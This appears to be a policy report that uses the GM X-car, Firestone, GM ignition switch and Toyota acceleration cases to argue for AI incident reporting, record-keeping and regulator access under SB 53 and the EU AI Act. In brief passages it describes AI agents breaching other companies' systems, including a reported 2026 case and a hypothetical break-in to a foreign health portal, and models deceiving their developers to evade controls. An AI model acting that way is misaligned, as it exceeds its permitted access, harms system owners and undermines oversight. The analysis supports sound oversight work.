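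The film proved little because NHTSA had staged the skid. The agency put the car on a slippery surface and told the driver not to ease off the brakes or steer out of the skid, and it did not explain this to the broadcasters. A staged test can show what happens once the wheels lock, but not how readily they lock in ordinary driving or whether other cars would do the same. NHTSA later adopted a policy of disclosing its test methods when it releases films. GAO's *Department of Transportation's Motor Vehicle Defect Testing Procedures Were Reasonable* (1984) found the agency's testing procedures reasonable but said its public announcements could be improved.

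### The comparison with other cars

Jackson based his decision mainly on brake tests. The two sides tested 302 X-cars and 528 other cars, generally as they came from their owners, so the results reflected wear. They also rebuilt the brakes on some cars to see how the makers had meant them to work.

NHTSA's own test results were some of the most damaging evidence against its case. On high-grip asphalt, the rear wheels locked first on 35% of the X-cars with post-recall parts and 92% of the comparison cars. On the slipperiest surface, the figures were 25% and 58%. The government objected that most of the comparison cars had rear-wheel drive, which usually makes the rear wheels lock first. The D.C. Circuit answered that most of the front-wheel-drive competitors were also more likely than X-cars to lock their rear wheels first. NHTSA then combined the worst measurements from different X-cars into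 a hypothetical "worst case", which its own engineers acknowledged was essentially speculation.

NHTSA could have made this comparison much earlier. According to GAO, NHTSA engineers included a Dodge Omni for comparison in their April 1981 test plan. They dropped it within two weeks and said the head of defect investigations had ordered them to. NHTSA did not run its own comparison until shortly before the trial. Testing one Omni would have settled little, but even a modest comparison in 1981 might have persuaded the agency to bring a narrower case.

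No test reproduced the skids that the drivers described. This is good evidence against a permanent brake imbalance, which measurements should reveal, but weaker evidence against an intermittent fault. Some witnesses had driven for months or years between skids.

### Accident figures and internal memos

GM presented accident statistics from two federal databases and ten states, in which X-cars had accident rates no worse than those of comparable cars and usually better, including for skidding accidents. The government replied that rear-wheel lockup was too rare to show up among the far more numerous accidents caused by drivers. Jackson thought the figures supported GM anyway. The D.C. Circuit called the government's arguments "substantial" and left them for another case.

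The government's experts never settled on a cause. One theory was that corrosion in the front brakes was responsible, but GM measured 19 cars and found no link between corrosion and braking force. Midway through the trial, NHTSA turned to the front lining material, but it behaved much like the linings in other cars. Near the end, NHTSA's head of enforcement conceded that the agency had no engineering explanation for the complaints.

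GM's documents looked worse for the company. Its test drivers had reported lockups in 1978, its president heard about them that December, and a task force then recommended starting production on schedule. A senior vice-president later wrote, "Don't you know that you never lock the rear wheel brakes first?!!" GM maintained that overheating had locked only one wheel in each incident, and that one locked wheel does not make a driver lose control.

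Jackson held that the documents might have confirmed GM's knowledge of a defect if other evidence had established one. Without that evidence, the documents proved only that "brake engineers have yet to devise the infallible braking system". The D.C. Circuit added that the vice-president was apparently mistaken, since other makers did design cars to lock their rear wheels first. Memos from worried employees are good evidence of what a company knew, but these memos could not show that X-cars skidded more than other cars.

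### What the appeal court decided

Judge Starr, writing for the D.C. Circuit, upheld the decision in a narrow ruling. He confirmed the rule from *Wheels* that the government need not give an engineering explanation, but added that a judge may consider the lack of one. Complaints alone might prove a defect in another case. But the government has to show that the vehicle is the cause, and skids have many other causes.

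In practice, the government can therefore prove such a case mainly by identifying a specific fault or by showing that the product fails more often than its peers. For a failure as ambiguous as a skid, peer comparison is close to a legal requirement unless the government can find the fault. The government had argued that peer comparison was irrelevant under *Wheels*, which makes sense for wheels because they should not break in ordinary use, however other makers' wheels perform.

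Even a much higher failure rate than other vehicles have may not be enough to prove a defect. Starr cited NHTSA's investigation of Ford transmissions that allegedly slipped from park into reverse. NHTSA claimed more than 23,000 reports, and GAO put the alleged deaths at over 250. NHTSA had found that Fords failed at a much higher rate than other vehicles, but it settled in 1980 without a recall because it doubted that it could prove a defect. The D.C. Circuit had upheld that settlement, partly because the drivers' own actions seemed to play a critical role.

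A recall based on peer comparison also cannot catch a fault that a whole industry shares, because it reaches only the products that are worse than the rest. A new standard can correct a common design, and in 1985 NHTSA proposed one under which the front wheels of future cars would lock first. Comparing Claude Fable 5 with other AI models has the same limit as comparing cars.

### Did the courts ask for too much?

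The government had argued that the complaints and GM's documents were enough to prove a defect in performance. The Center for Auto Safety criticized both rulings and concluded from them that the government had lost because it could not identify a specific mechanical fault. Starr's opinion expressly rejects that reading, but the Center's concern has some basis. If drivers cannot diagnose a fault, tests do not reproduce it, and accident records are not detailed enough to reveal it, the government has almost no way to prove it.

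The Center also objected to the courts' holding that GM's two recalls were voluntary, despite the threat of litigation, and so not bound by the Act's rules on remedies and notices to owners. It warned that NHTSA would now need a final decision in every case to make those rules apply. The rules matter because a company that denies any defect has an obvious reason to choose a cheap repair. When NHTSA surveyed owners after the 1981 recall, 288 of the 505 who added comments reported that the repair had not solved the problem, though dissatisfied owners are more likely to comment.

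For the cars still on the road in 1987, however, the evidence was weak, and a recall might have made them more dangerous. The government suggested shifting more of the braking to the front wheels, but Jackson found that this would lengthen stopping distances and cause more front-wheel skids. In an alternative ruling, he held that a court should weigh the severity of a risk, its frequency compared with the general population, and the consequences of reducing it. The D.C. Circuit did not rule on that approach.

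The government's evidence was stronger for the cars that GM had already recalled. In GM's own analysis, manual X-cars drew about nine times as many complaints per car as automatics, and NHTSA's 1981 tests pointed to the linings in the manual cars. But the government tried to prove a defect in the whole class, and stronger evidence about some of the cars was not enough for that.

Jackson objected that the government had come to court with little more than "a reasonable suspicion" and had skipped the agency hearing that could have produced a proper record. He did not blame it for suing quickly, given the chance that a million cars were unpredictably dangerous. Suspicion of a serious hazard can justify an urgent investigation, and perhaps temporary restrictions, but Jackson required proof before he would order a recall.

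The evidence that the defeat made NHTSA less willing to litigate is limited. It comes from GAO's *Motor Vehicle Safety*, a 1990 review of a consumer group's charge that the agency had improperly closed 25 defect investigations. GAO found that NHTSA had closed 21 of them because it considered the risks too small, one because it had lost a federal appeal, and three because they resembled the case it had lost. That case was probably the X-car litigation. If so, the defeat led NHTSA to close at least three other investigations, though the evidence in those may have been just as weak.

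## Firestone tires and General Motors ignition switches: evidence kept from the regulator

NHTSA had thousands of complaints and GM's own memos when the X-car trial began. It knew much less about the Firestone tires on Ford Explorers, and people had been dying for years before it opened an investigation. The agency could have subpoenaed the companies' records but had seen little reason to. Congress responded in 2000 by requiring manufacturers to report early signs of trouble. NHTSA then received thousands of reports on cars with a faulty GM ignition switch but missed the defect for a decade.

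### The tires on the Ford Explorer

In a tread separation, a tire's tread and outer steel belt peel away from the belt beneath. At highway speed the driver can lose control, and a tall vehicle such as the Ford Explorer may roll over. NHTSA's Engineering Analysis attributed many crashes, injuries and deaths to such failures in Firestone's ATX and Wilderness AT tires. By 2001 the agency had reports of 271 deaths.

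Firestone and Ford held most of the evidence. Firestone had the warranty and injury claims, because tire makers usually provide the warranty on tires. Ford knew about failures abroad and began replacing the tires on Explorers in Saudi Arabia in 1999, and later in Venezuela and Southeast Asia. American law did not require either company to report the claims or the foreign replacements to NHTSA.

The first warnings came from outsiders. Samuel Boyden, a researcher at the insurer State Farm who later appeared at the U.S. House of Representatives (2000) hearings on the tires, told NHTSA in 1998 about 21 claims. The agency did not see a trend in 21 claims spread over millions of tires and several years of driving. In February 2000 the Houston television station KHOU broadcast a report on fatal crashes, and more complaints followed. NHTSA opened an investigation in May, and in August Firestone recalled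 14.4 million tires, about 6.5 million of them still in use. Publicity had made the complaint count unreliable in the X-car case, but here Firestone's claims files predated the broadcast and confirmed the pattern in the complaints.

Ford blamed the tires, pointing out that Explorers on Goodyear tires had far fewer failures. Firestone accepted that some of its tires were defective, but argued that Ford had recommended too low a tire pressure and that the Explorer was too hard to control after a tread separation. Firestone recalled Wilderness AT tires from only one plant, in Decatur, Illinois. NHTSA later found a wider defect, in Wilderness AT tires made before May 1998 and fitted to sport utility vehicles. It turned down Firestone's request to investigate the Explorer. Evidence could be split in the same way between a company that develops an AI model and another that builds a product on it.

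### What the TREAD Act made manufacturers report

Congress passed the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act within weeks of the hearings. Until then, according to NHTSA's *Early Warning Reporting, Foreign Defect Reporting* (2012), the agency had relied mainly on owners' complaints and manufacturers' service bulletins. Larger vehicle manufacturers now have to file four kinds of data every quarter:

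- production figures;
- claims and notices of deaths and injuries;
- counts of property damage claims, consumer complaints, warranty claims and field reports;
- copies of field reports, other than those from dealers, that involve listed components, a fire or a rollover.

NHTSA can use the counts to see that a problem may be growing, and the individual reports to trace particular incidents. Manufacturers must also report foreign recalls and safety campaigns on vehicles or tires substantially similar to those they sell in the United States. Under this rule, Ford would have had to report its tire replacements in Saudi Arabia.

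The Congressional Research Service's *Firestone Tire Recall* explains that the Act was also meant to strengthen penalties. The Act raised the maximum civil penalty for a related series of violations from $925,000 to $15 million, and Congress has since raised it above $100 million. People who deliberately mislead NHTSA about a defect that kills or seriously injures someone can go to prison for up to 15 years.

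Congress had less success in improving how NHTSA used data. After a Firestone hearing, Senator John McCain asked the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General for what became its *Review of the Office of Defects Investigation, National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2002). The review found that NHTSA often relied on incomplete and "flawed" data, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA taken to task* (2002).

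### How a key could switch off an air bag

GM fitted the faulty ignition switch to the Saturn Ion, the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars. It disabled the air bags in five steps:

1. A spring-loaded plunger was supposed to hold the switch in the "Run" position, but its grip was weak. In McSwain Engineering's *General Motors Ignition Switch* (2014), a 2005 switch took 9.24 newton-centimeters of torque to turn out of Run, against 17.57 for a new replacement.
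2. A driver's knee, a heavy key ring or a jolt turned the switch to "Accessory".
3. The engine stopped while the car was moving, and the driver lost power steering and power brakes.
4. The air bags stopped working too, because they deployed only with the switch in Run.
5. The car crashed and the air bags did not inflate.

A GM slide, *Front Airbag Non-Deployment* (2014), describes cars that left the road or hit something small shortly before a more serious impact. That sequence made the fault easy to miss, because an investigator could blame the driver for leaving the road and attribute the air bags' failure to an unusual crash.

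### What GM's engineers knew

GM hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why the recall had taken so long. Valukas (2014), in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, told a Senate subcommittee that a single engineer had approved a switch far below GM's specification. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) reported that the engineer, Ray DeGiorgio, signed a 2002 email to the supplier as "Ray (tired of the switch from hell) DeGiorgio".

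By 2004 GM engineers knew that the cars stalled, but they treated stalling as a customer satisfaction problem. They believed drivers could still steer to the side of the road, and they did not realize that the air bags stopped working when the engine shut off. So they debated whether a repair was worth the money, and rejected a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car.

In February 2005 GM sent its dealers a notice warning of a possible "stall", which it blamed on the switch's low torque. GM asked dealers to advise customers to take unessential items off their key chains, according to *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014). It did not send the notice to owners, so they depended on their dealers for the warning, much as owners had in the days of the silent recall. GM left the word "stall" out of a later bulletin because it considered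 it a "hot" word that might suggest a safety problem.

In 2006 DeGiorgio approved a stronger switch but did not change its part number. GM investigators later noticed that the air bag failures had largely stopped after the 2007 model year. A changed part would have explained this, but GM's records showed the same switch in every year, which led the investigators away from the real cause. One of them asked DeGiorgio about it in 2009, and he denied making a change. He has since said that he does not remember authorizing it. GM learned the truth in 2013, when an expert working for a law firm suing the company X-rayed two switches and found that they differed. GM took another 10 months to begin the recall.

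Valukas attributed the delay mainly to incompetence and a lack of urgency. The Center for Auto Safety (2014) called his report a corporate defense and objected that he had not considered how GM handled the death and injury reports it filed with NHTSA. His explanation is plausible for 2004 and 2005, but it cannot account for the last two years of the delay. In 2015 GM admitted failing to disclose the defect and forfeited $900 million. *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) states that some GM staff knew by spring 2012 that the switch could disable air bags. The company told NHTSA about 20 months later, although the rules required it to do so within five days.

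GM recalled about 700,000 vehicles in February 2014, and the total eventually reached 8.7 million. The company had acknowledged 15 deaths by September 2015. CNNMoney (2015) reported that the final count from GM's compensation fund was 124 deaths and 275 injuries, with payments of $594.5 million. These figures come from decisions on compensation claims, not from an engineering finding on each crash.

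### Why NHTSA twice declined to investigate

GM withheld its conclusions from NHTSA, but much of the underlying evidence reached the agency. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) counted about 15,600 field reports and 2,000 death and injury reports that GM filed between 2003 and 2013 on the vehicles it later recalled. Owners and others sent NHTSA 9,266 complaints.

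The records covered every kind of problem, and mislabeling hid the ones about the ignition switch. In September 2003 an Ion driver reported that knocking the keys with a knee had shut off the engine three times, twice at 65 miles per hour. NHTSA's contractors filed the complaint under headlight switches. GM filed one employee's account of the same fault under engine cooling, another under electrical faults, and a service bulletin about it under steering.

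A Wisconsin state trooper, Keith Young, worked out the connection between the ignition switch and the air bags while investigating a 2006 Cobalt crash that killed two teenagers. He found that the switch was in the Accessory position and the air bags had not deployed. He searched NHTSA's public complaints, found five about Cobalts shutting off on the road, and concluded that the key had probably turned before the impact. GM gave NHTSA his report in June 2007 but coded the crash as involving none of the listed components. Two NHTSA employees reviewed the report without noting his explanation.

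In September 2007 a NHTSA employee proposed an investigation of air bag failures in Cobalts and Ions, citing 29 crashes, 11 injuries and four deaths. A panel rejected the proposal in November and recorded no reason. Staff later told the inspector general's auditors that the panel had attributed the failures to unbelted drivers and cars leaving the road. An air bag investigator had also advised against an investigation because the complaint rate was similar to that of comparable cars. The panel asked for the issue to be monitored, but the employee responsible left in 2008 and nobody took over the monitoring.

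In 2010, new complaints led another employee to reconsider the proposal. The investigator updated his analysis and found that the complaint rate was falling, so the employee dropped the idea.

Both decisions therefore relied partly on peer comparison, which the courts had made important in the X-car case. The method was reasonable, but complaints were a poor measure. In 2011 NHTSA compared 22 vehicles with possible air bag problems. The Cobalt ranked 15th for complaints, but in the manufacturers' reports it ranked fourth for deaths and second for injuries. NHTSA also treated stalling and air bag failure as separate problems, even though the link between them was the best clue to the cause.

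NHTSA had too few people with the right training. In 2014 one employee screened about 330 complaints a day, alongside other work, and set aside roughly 90% of them. The staff who assessed air bag complaints had no training in air bags. In 2012 GM began submitting documents in a newer file format that NHTSA's software could not read, and nobody noticed until after the recall.

NHTSA also took manufacturers' reports largely on trust. It had the power to inspect their records but had never used it, and the head of its defects office called this an "honor system". One manufacturer left out about 1,700 death and injury claims. Others wrote "strange odor" in their field reports to avoid the word "fire". IndustryWeek's *US Auto Regulator Admits Failures in GM Ignition Switch Case* reported that the agency, in its own review, admitted it had discounted or not fully investigated explanations from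 outsiders.

### When AI developers have to report an incident

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, is the nearest American counterpart to the TREAD Act for AI. It covers frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

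The definition is narrow. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, materializes and does harm;
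- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Only the last of SB 53's categories of reportable incident can apply before anyone is harmed. Under the others, GM would not have had to report the Ion that shut off at 65 miles per hour, because nobody was hurt. The TREAD Act makes patterns easier to spot because it also requires manufacturers to report minor complaints and warranty claims. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million, which is small for the companies with the most duties under the law, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

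*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. It notes that California still has to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. In November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom proposed cutting most reporting deadlines to 48 hours, and to 24 hours for "imminent catastrophic risks", according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). The proposal also includes independent audits and emergency shutdown powers.

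The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". Serious incidents include deaths; serious damage to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice under the Act adds deadlines for a first report: two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

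### A breach abroad as a test

An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by operating software itself. Newsweek reported that agents OpenAI was testing breached the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in the summer of 2026. To see how the reporting rules would handle a less visible breach, suppose that a developer's agent broke into a foreign government's health insurance portal in June and did little direct damage, and that the government did not learn of it until September.

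On those facts, SB 53 would probably not require the developer to report the breach. The law's rule on unauthorized access covers a model's own weights, whereas the agent got into someone else's system, and the breach's minor effects fall far short of a catastrophe. The developer would have to report it only if the agent had also deceived the developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. A 48-hour deadline would not change this unless California also widened its definition of a reportable incident. The EU's five-day deadline might apply to a similar breach in Europe if the AI Office considered it serious.

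A report to California might not reach the foreign government anyway. State officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but SB 53 does not mention foreign governments or the owners of affected systems. An AI law could require developers to notify the regulator and the owner of any system that a model enters without permission. American regulators would also want to know about breaches abroad, for the same reason that NHTSA needed to know about tire failures in Saudi Arabia. Foreign evidence may be even more relevant with AI, since customers in different countries often use the same hosted model.

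SB 53's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident. A developer that seldom checks what its agents have done could therefore report very late without breaking the rule. It would be safer to start the period when the developer knew about the incident, or should have known from its own records.

### The records an AI regulator would need

An incident report tells investigators where to look. To establish what went wrong and how often, they would need the developer's own records.

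| Record | What it would help establish | Vehicle counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of requests, answers and agents' actions | What the model did, and what the user asked for | Complaints and field reports |
| Usage totals for each version | The failure rate | Production figures |
| Version history | Which model and safeguards were running at the time | Part numbers |
| Internal test results | What the developer knew, and when | GM's tests of the prototype switch |

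The version history may be the easiest to neglect. A developer can change a hosted model's weights, standing instructions or safeguards without changing the product's name. If it fixes a fault without disclosing it, investigators who test the current version will find nothing wrong and may conclude that the earlier reports were mistaken. The law should require developers to assign a new identifier for every change that could affect safety and to keep a working copy of each version they replace. Investigators could then run the old version on the requests that caused the trouble, often many times, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. The developer of an open-weight model could keep old versions too, but it would not have logs from copies that other people run.

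SB 53 preserves little of this evidence. Developers may redact the safety documents they publish but must keep the unredacted information for five years. That rule does not cover logs or old versions of a model. Five years would also be too short for a fault like GM's, since GM recalled the switch 12 years after approving it.

Privacy is a good reason not to keep every log, since logs can contain users' medical details, legal problems and confidential work. Some business customers also pay for services that do not retain their data. The TREAD Act's combination of counts and individual reports is a reasonable compromise. Developers could routinely file counts of incidents by type and model version, and hand over individual logs, with names removed, only for a specific investigation. Once an incident became known, the regulator could order the developer to stop deleting relevant records. The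 regulator would also need to check samples of the logs behind the counts, because a developer could otherwise mislabel its failures, as carmakers did when they reported fires as odors.

Trade secrecy is a better reason to limit publication than to withhold records from a regulator. Some details, such as a working jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's safeguards), should also stay confidential for safety. But SB 53 exempts all incident reports from California's public records law, and from 2027 the public will get only an annual summary of anonymized, aggregated information. Young solved the Cobalt crash with the help of complaints that NHTSA had put online, and the expert who discovered the part change could examine the switches himself. Outsiders cannot take a hosted model apart, so they depend more on what the government publishes. For each incident, the government should publish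 at least the date, model version, type of failure and harm caused.

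## Toyota acceleration: a suspected software fault that tests did not find

Even full access to a product and its records may not settle whether it is defective. Many drivers blamed Toyota's electronic throttle for runaway cars, and in 2010 the company let government engineers study the throttle's source code and drawings and question its designers. The engineers found no electronic fault that could explain the runaways. In 2013, a software expert working for crash victims told an Oklahoma jury that he had found such a fault, and the jury held Toyota liable.

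### Floor mats, sticking pedals and the electronic throttle

In the 2002 Camry, Toyota replaced the mechanical link between the accelerator pedal and the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine. Sensors measured the pedal's position, and a computer controlled how far the throttle opened. According to NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011), the agency looked into unintended acceleration in Toyota vehicles eight times between 2003 and 2009. Two of these inquiries led to recalls of parts that could trap the pedal, and the other six ended without a recall.

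One of the two began in 2007 with five complaints about the Lexus ES350. Drivers reported that after they accelerated on purpose, the car kept accelerating when they lifted their foot off the pedal. NHTSA found that a loose rubber floor mat could hold the pedal down, and Toyota recalled 55,000 mats. In August 2009, an ES350 on loan from a dealer crashed near San Diego, killing a family of four. The car had a mat designed for a larger Lexus. Three days earlier, another customer had complained that the mat in the same car trapped the pedal.

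NHTSA then pressed Toyota to change the pedal itself. Toyota recalled 3.8 million vehicles over floor mats in October 2009 and another 1.1 million in January 2010. That January it also recalled 2.3 million vehicles because friction could make the pedal stick. Some of these were already in the floor-mat recall.

Many complaints did not fit either fault. Drivers said the car had surged while they were parking and the brakes had not held it, but mechanics found nothing wrong afterwards. At congressional hearings in early 2010, some witnesses blamed the electronics. David Gilbert, a professor at Southern Illinois University, had made Toyotas accelerate by introducing electrical faults, but his experiments did not show whether such faults ever occurred on the road. In March 2010 NHTSA asked NASA to find out.

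### How NASA looked for a fault

NASA's engineers started by assuming that the electronics had a flaw and tried to find it. According to NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA)* (2011), they looked for one that could open the throttle without leaving a trouble code, the record that a car's computer stores when it detects a fault. They concentrated on the 2005 Camry.

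The investigation began with the 426,911 complaints of all kinds that NHTSA had received since 2000. Reviewers classed 9,698 of them as unintended acceleration, and 3,054 of those involved Toyota vehicles, including 831 about Camrys. Complaints had not risen consistently when Toyota introduced electronic throttles, but they did rise with publicity, as they had for the X-cars. By NHTSA's count, 71% of the Toyota complaints arrived after the company announced the October 2009 recall.

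For the hardware tests, NHTSA bought six Camrys from owners who had complained. The engineers exposed the cars to radio waves much stronger than certification tests require. Some engines slowed down or stalled, but none sped up.

The software study ran from mid-April to mid-August 2010 and covered more than 280,000 lines of code. The team used automated tools to search for common programming errors, built models of the throttle logic, and checked those models against real cars. But the engineers could not watch what happened inside the engine computer as it ran, and they did not study faults that depend on very small margins of timing.

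### Tin whiskers and near misses

The most striking physical evidence was a faulty accelerator pedal that the owner of a 2002 Toyota had kept. Each pedal has two sensors, so that the computer can compare their signals. In this pedal, a tin whisker, a hair-like crystal that can grow from tin-plated metal, had connected the two sensors. NASA reproduced the short circuit in a 2005 Camry. If the driver pressed the pedal slowly, the car responded jerkily and could reach full throttle. Releasing the pedal still closed the throttle, and the brakes still worked.

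The throttle could open wide without the driver's foot on the pedal only if the car had a second electrical fault. The two faults would have to fall within narrow ranges of resistance, affect the right wires and occur in the right order, in some cases within half a second of each other. Otherwise the computer would store a trouble code and limit the engine's power.

NASA reasoned that if such pairs of faults were happening, near misses would be far more common and would leave many trouble codes in the warranty records. NHTSA found only 404 warranty claims with pedal-signal codes among about 3.4 million Camrys. This is a good argument because it uses field evidence to judge how often something happens when laboratory tests had only shown that it could. But it works only for faults that usually leave a code. NASA also considered a malfunction in the main processor's software that would open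 the throttle without leaving a code. Warranty records could not rule that out, so NASA had to rely on its review of the software, in which it found no such malfunction.

NHTSA separately inspected 58 vehicles after crashes or other incidents. It excluded 18 because the event recorder, which stores data from the last few seconds before a crash, had no usable data, or because the car had not accelerated unintentionally. In one of the remaining 40, a floor mat had trapped the pedal. NHTSA concluded that the driver had most likely pressed the wrong pedal in the other 39.

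That is strong evidence about the typical complaint but weaker evidence against a rare fault. Even if the 40 had been a random sample, finding no electronic failures among them would be consistent with electronics causing up to about 7% of such incidents. The inspections also provide little evidence about the 2005 Camry, whose recorder stored no pre-crash data.

### What the study concluded

NASA found no proof that the electronics caused the unintended acceleration, but wrote that this "does not mean it could not occur". It also did not find the electronics to be "a likely cause of large throttle openings" like those in the complaints. Elsewhere it wrote that the absence of proof "does not vindicate the system", because no reasonable amount of testing can prove that such complex electronics and software have no errors.

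U.S. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood and Toyota both made stronger claims than the study supports. When the Department of Transportation released the results in February 2011, LaHood declared, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas." Toyota welcomed the study and said its throttle was designed and tested to ensure that uncommanded acceleration "cannot occur".

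A clean test result is weak evidence if the test was unlikely to expose a real fault. NASA estimated that drivers reported unintended acceleration about once in every 1.4 billion miles. Toyota's system tests from 2005 to 2010 covered 35 million miles. If incidents were as rare as reports of them, those tests had about a one in 40 chance of producing one. Even if there were ten incidents for every report, the tests would probably have produced none. Road testing could therefore hardly have settled the question, so much depended on the code review and the field evidence.

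Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a research firm that works with plaintiffs' lawyers, objected that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to determine how NHTSA and NASA had reached their conclusions. NHTSA had withheld the warranty data while it considered a request to keep them confidential. It published a less redacted version of its report two months after the original.

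### Did NHTSA know enough about electronics?

NHTSA had also asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to review its handling of unintended acceleration. In its 2012 report, the review committee thought NHTSA's investigations justified closing the Toyota case, but found it "troubling" that the agency could not convincingly answer public concerns, according to Automotive Fleet's *NRC Recommends More Aggressive Steps to Address Electronics-Related Auto Safety Concerns*. Electronic throttles are simple and mature compared with newer vehicle electronics, so the next dispute would probably be harder. The committee thought NHTSA could not realistically employ every kind of specialist it might need, and recommended a standing panel of outside experts.

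NHTSA replied that it already had "considerable experience" with vehicle electronics and was strengthening its expertise, according to *Occupational Health & Safety*'s "More Auto Oversight Needed After Toyota Sudden Acceleration Problems, Panel Says" (2012). But the agency had needed NASA to examine the throttle.

According to a footnote in the National Academies' *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics*, NHTSA investigates defects that have proved hazardous. It does not consider it part of its mission to search a system for every weakness that could plausibly be dangerous. This approach follows from a law that makes the government prove a defect, but it means that a rare software fault may get little official attention until people are hurt. Extra staff would not solve this problem.

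### The Bookout trial

In September 2007 Jean Bookout was leaving an Oklahoma highway in her 2005 Camry when, by her account, the car would not slow down. The crash injured her and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Claims Journal (2013) reported during the trial that none of Toyota's recalls for unintended acceleration covered the car, and that the plaintiffs blamed the electronic throttle. Toyota blamed driver error.

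Their main software witness was Michael Barr, an engineer hired by lawyers suing Toyota. In *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration*, Barr (2013) wrote that he had led a team of seven engineers studying the source code since January 2012. By the time of the trial, they had studied it for about 21 months, compared with NASA's four. They worked in a secure room, where guards made sure nobody took paper in or out.

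An engine computer runs many small programs, called tasks, in turn. Barr's theory centered on one that he called Task X:

1. A bit in the computer's memory changes, because of a hardware disturbance or a software bug.
2. The bit belongs to the operating system's record of which tasks to run, so Task X stops.
3. Task X controls the throttle, which stays open when the driver releases the accelerator.
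4. Task X also runs many of the checks that should detect a fault, so the computer may store no trouble code.
5. If the driver was already braking when the task stopped, a backup check does not act until the driver's foot comes completely off the brake.

The last step is alarming because few drivers in a runaway car would let go of the brake.

Engineers for the plaintiffs demonstrated the later steps by deliberately stopping the task in test cars. In one run, with cruise control set at 68 miles per hour, the car accelerated past 90 and the fail-safes did not intervene for 30 seconds. But nobody showed that a bit had changed in Bookout's car, or that Task X had ever stopped by itself on the road. NASA had noted that Toyotas could not record the state of the software before such an incident, so the evidence would have been lost even if Barr was right.

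Barr also challenged NASA's assumption that the computer's memory could detect and correct changed bits. *Toyota's killer firmware* (Dunn, 2013) reported that Toyota had claimed this protection for the 2005 Camry's main processor, but that the processor did not have it. The software kept second copies of some important values but, according to Barr, not of the operating system's record of tasks. These claims are the most useful part of his evidence for a regulator because anyone with the hardware and code could check them.

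On October 24, 2013, the jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million. The parties settled before the jury could consider punitive damages. The software evidence may not have been decisive. A lawyer for the plaintiffs told Safety Research & Strategies (2013) that Toyota could not explain away the skid marks, which "showed that she was braking". The skid marks are good evidence against the theory that the driver pressed only the accelerator by mistake, but they do not show why the throttle was open.

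### Why a jury and a regulator can disagree

A jury in a case like Bookout's decides what probably caused one crash, and it can combine the driver's account, the marks on the road and an expert's theory to do so. Its verdict does not bind other juries. Juries in New York and Philadelphia had already found for Toyota in other injury cases.

NHTSA also has to prove its case on the balance of probabilities, but for a whole class of vehicles. It would have had to show a significant number of failures and connect them to the throttle. Barr's theory offered a possible cause but no failure rate, and the complaints could not supply one because most of them seemed to have other explanations. So NHTSA could have accepted the Bookout verdict and still lacked grounds for a recall. Ignoring such a verdict would still be a mistake. The expert may have found something that government engineers missed, so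 a regulator should at least have its own experts repeat the work.

### The criminal settlement

In March 2014 the U.S. Department of Justice charged Toyota with wire fraud and agreed to defer the prosecution. Toyota paid $1.2 billion, accepted an independent monitor and admitted that it had misled consumers by concealing and making deceptive statements about two safety problems, pedals trapped by floor mats and pedals that stuck. In late 2009 the company had assured the public it had dealt with the root cause of the acceleration, although it knew about the sticking pedals and had not recalled every model with the floor-mat problem. The judge who approved the deal called this a "reprehensible picture of corporate misconduct", the Associated Press (2014) reported.

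The settlement shows why investigators should verify what a company tells them about its product, including basic facts such as what kind of memory it uses. The settlement is not evidence of a software fault.

### Time, money and failures that will not repeat

Four months was enough time for NASA to rule out many simple errors, but not to clear the software. But a regulator often cannot wait two years before acting. It could set a deadline for interim findings and let the experts keep their access afterwards, so that they can re-examine the system if new field reports or an outsider's theory give them reason to. An AI developer should have to give the experts the version involved in the incidents, its safeguards and enough computing power to run it many times.

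Funding affects who can investigate a suspected fault. NHTSA paid for NASA's work, but it had already closed several inquiries into the throttle, so it had a reason to hope NASA would find nothing. Barr's clients, who needed him to find a fault, could afford a long search because one federal court alone had about 200 death and injury cases pending against Toyota. Victims of a rarer failure might not have the money for one. For AI, a fee on large developers could pay for experts chosen by the regulator, provided those experts may publish their methods and any disagreements. Experts for injured users should be able to examine the same system under the same confidentiality rules.

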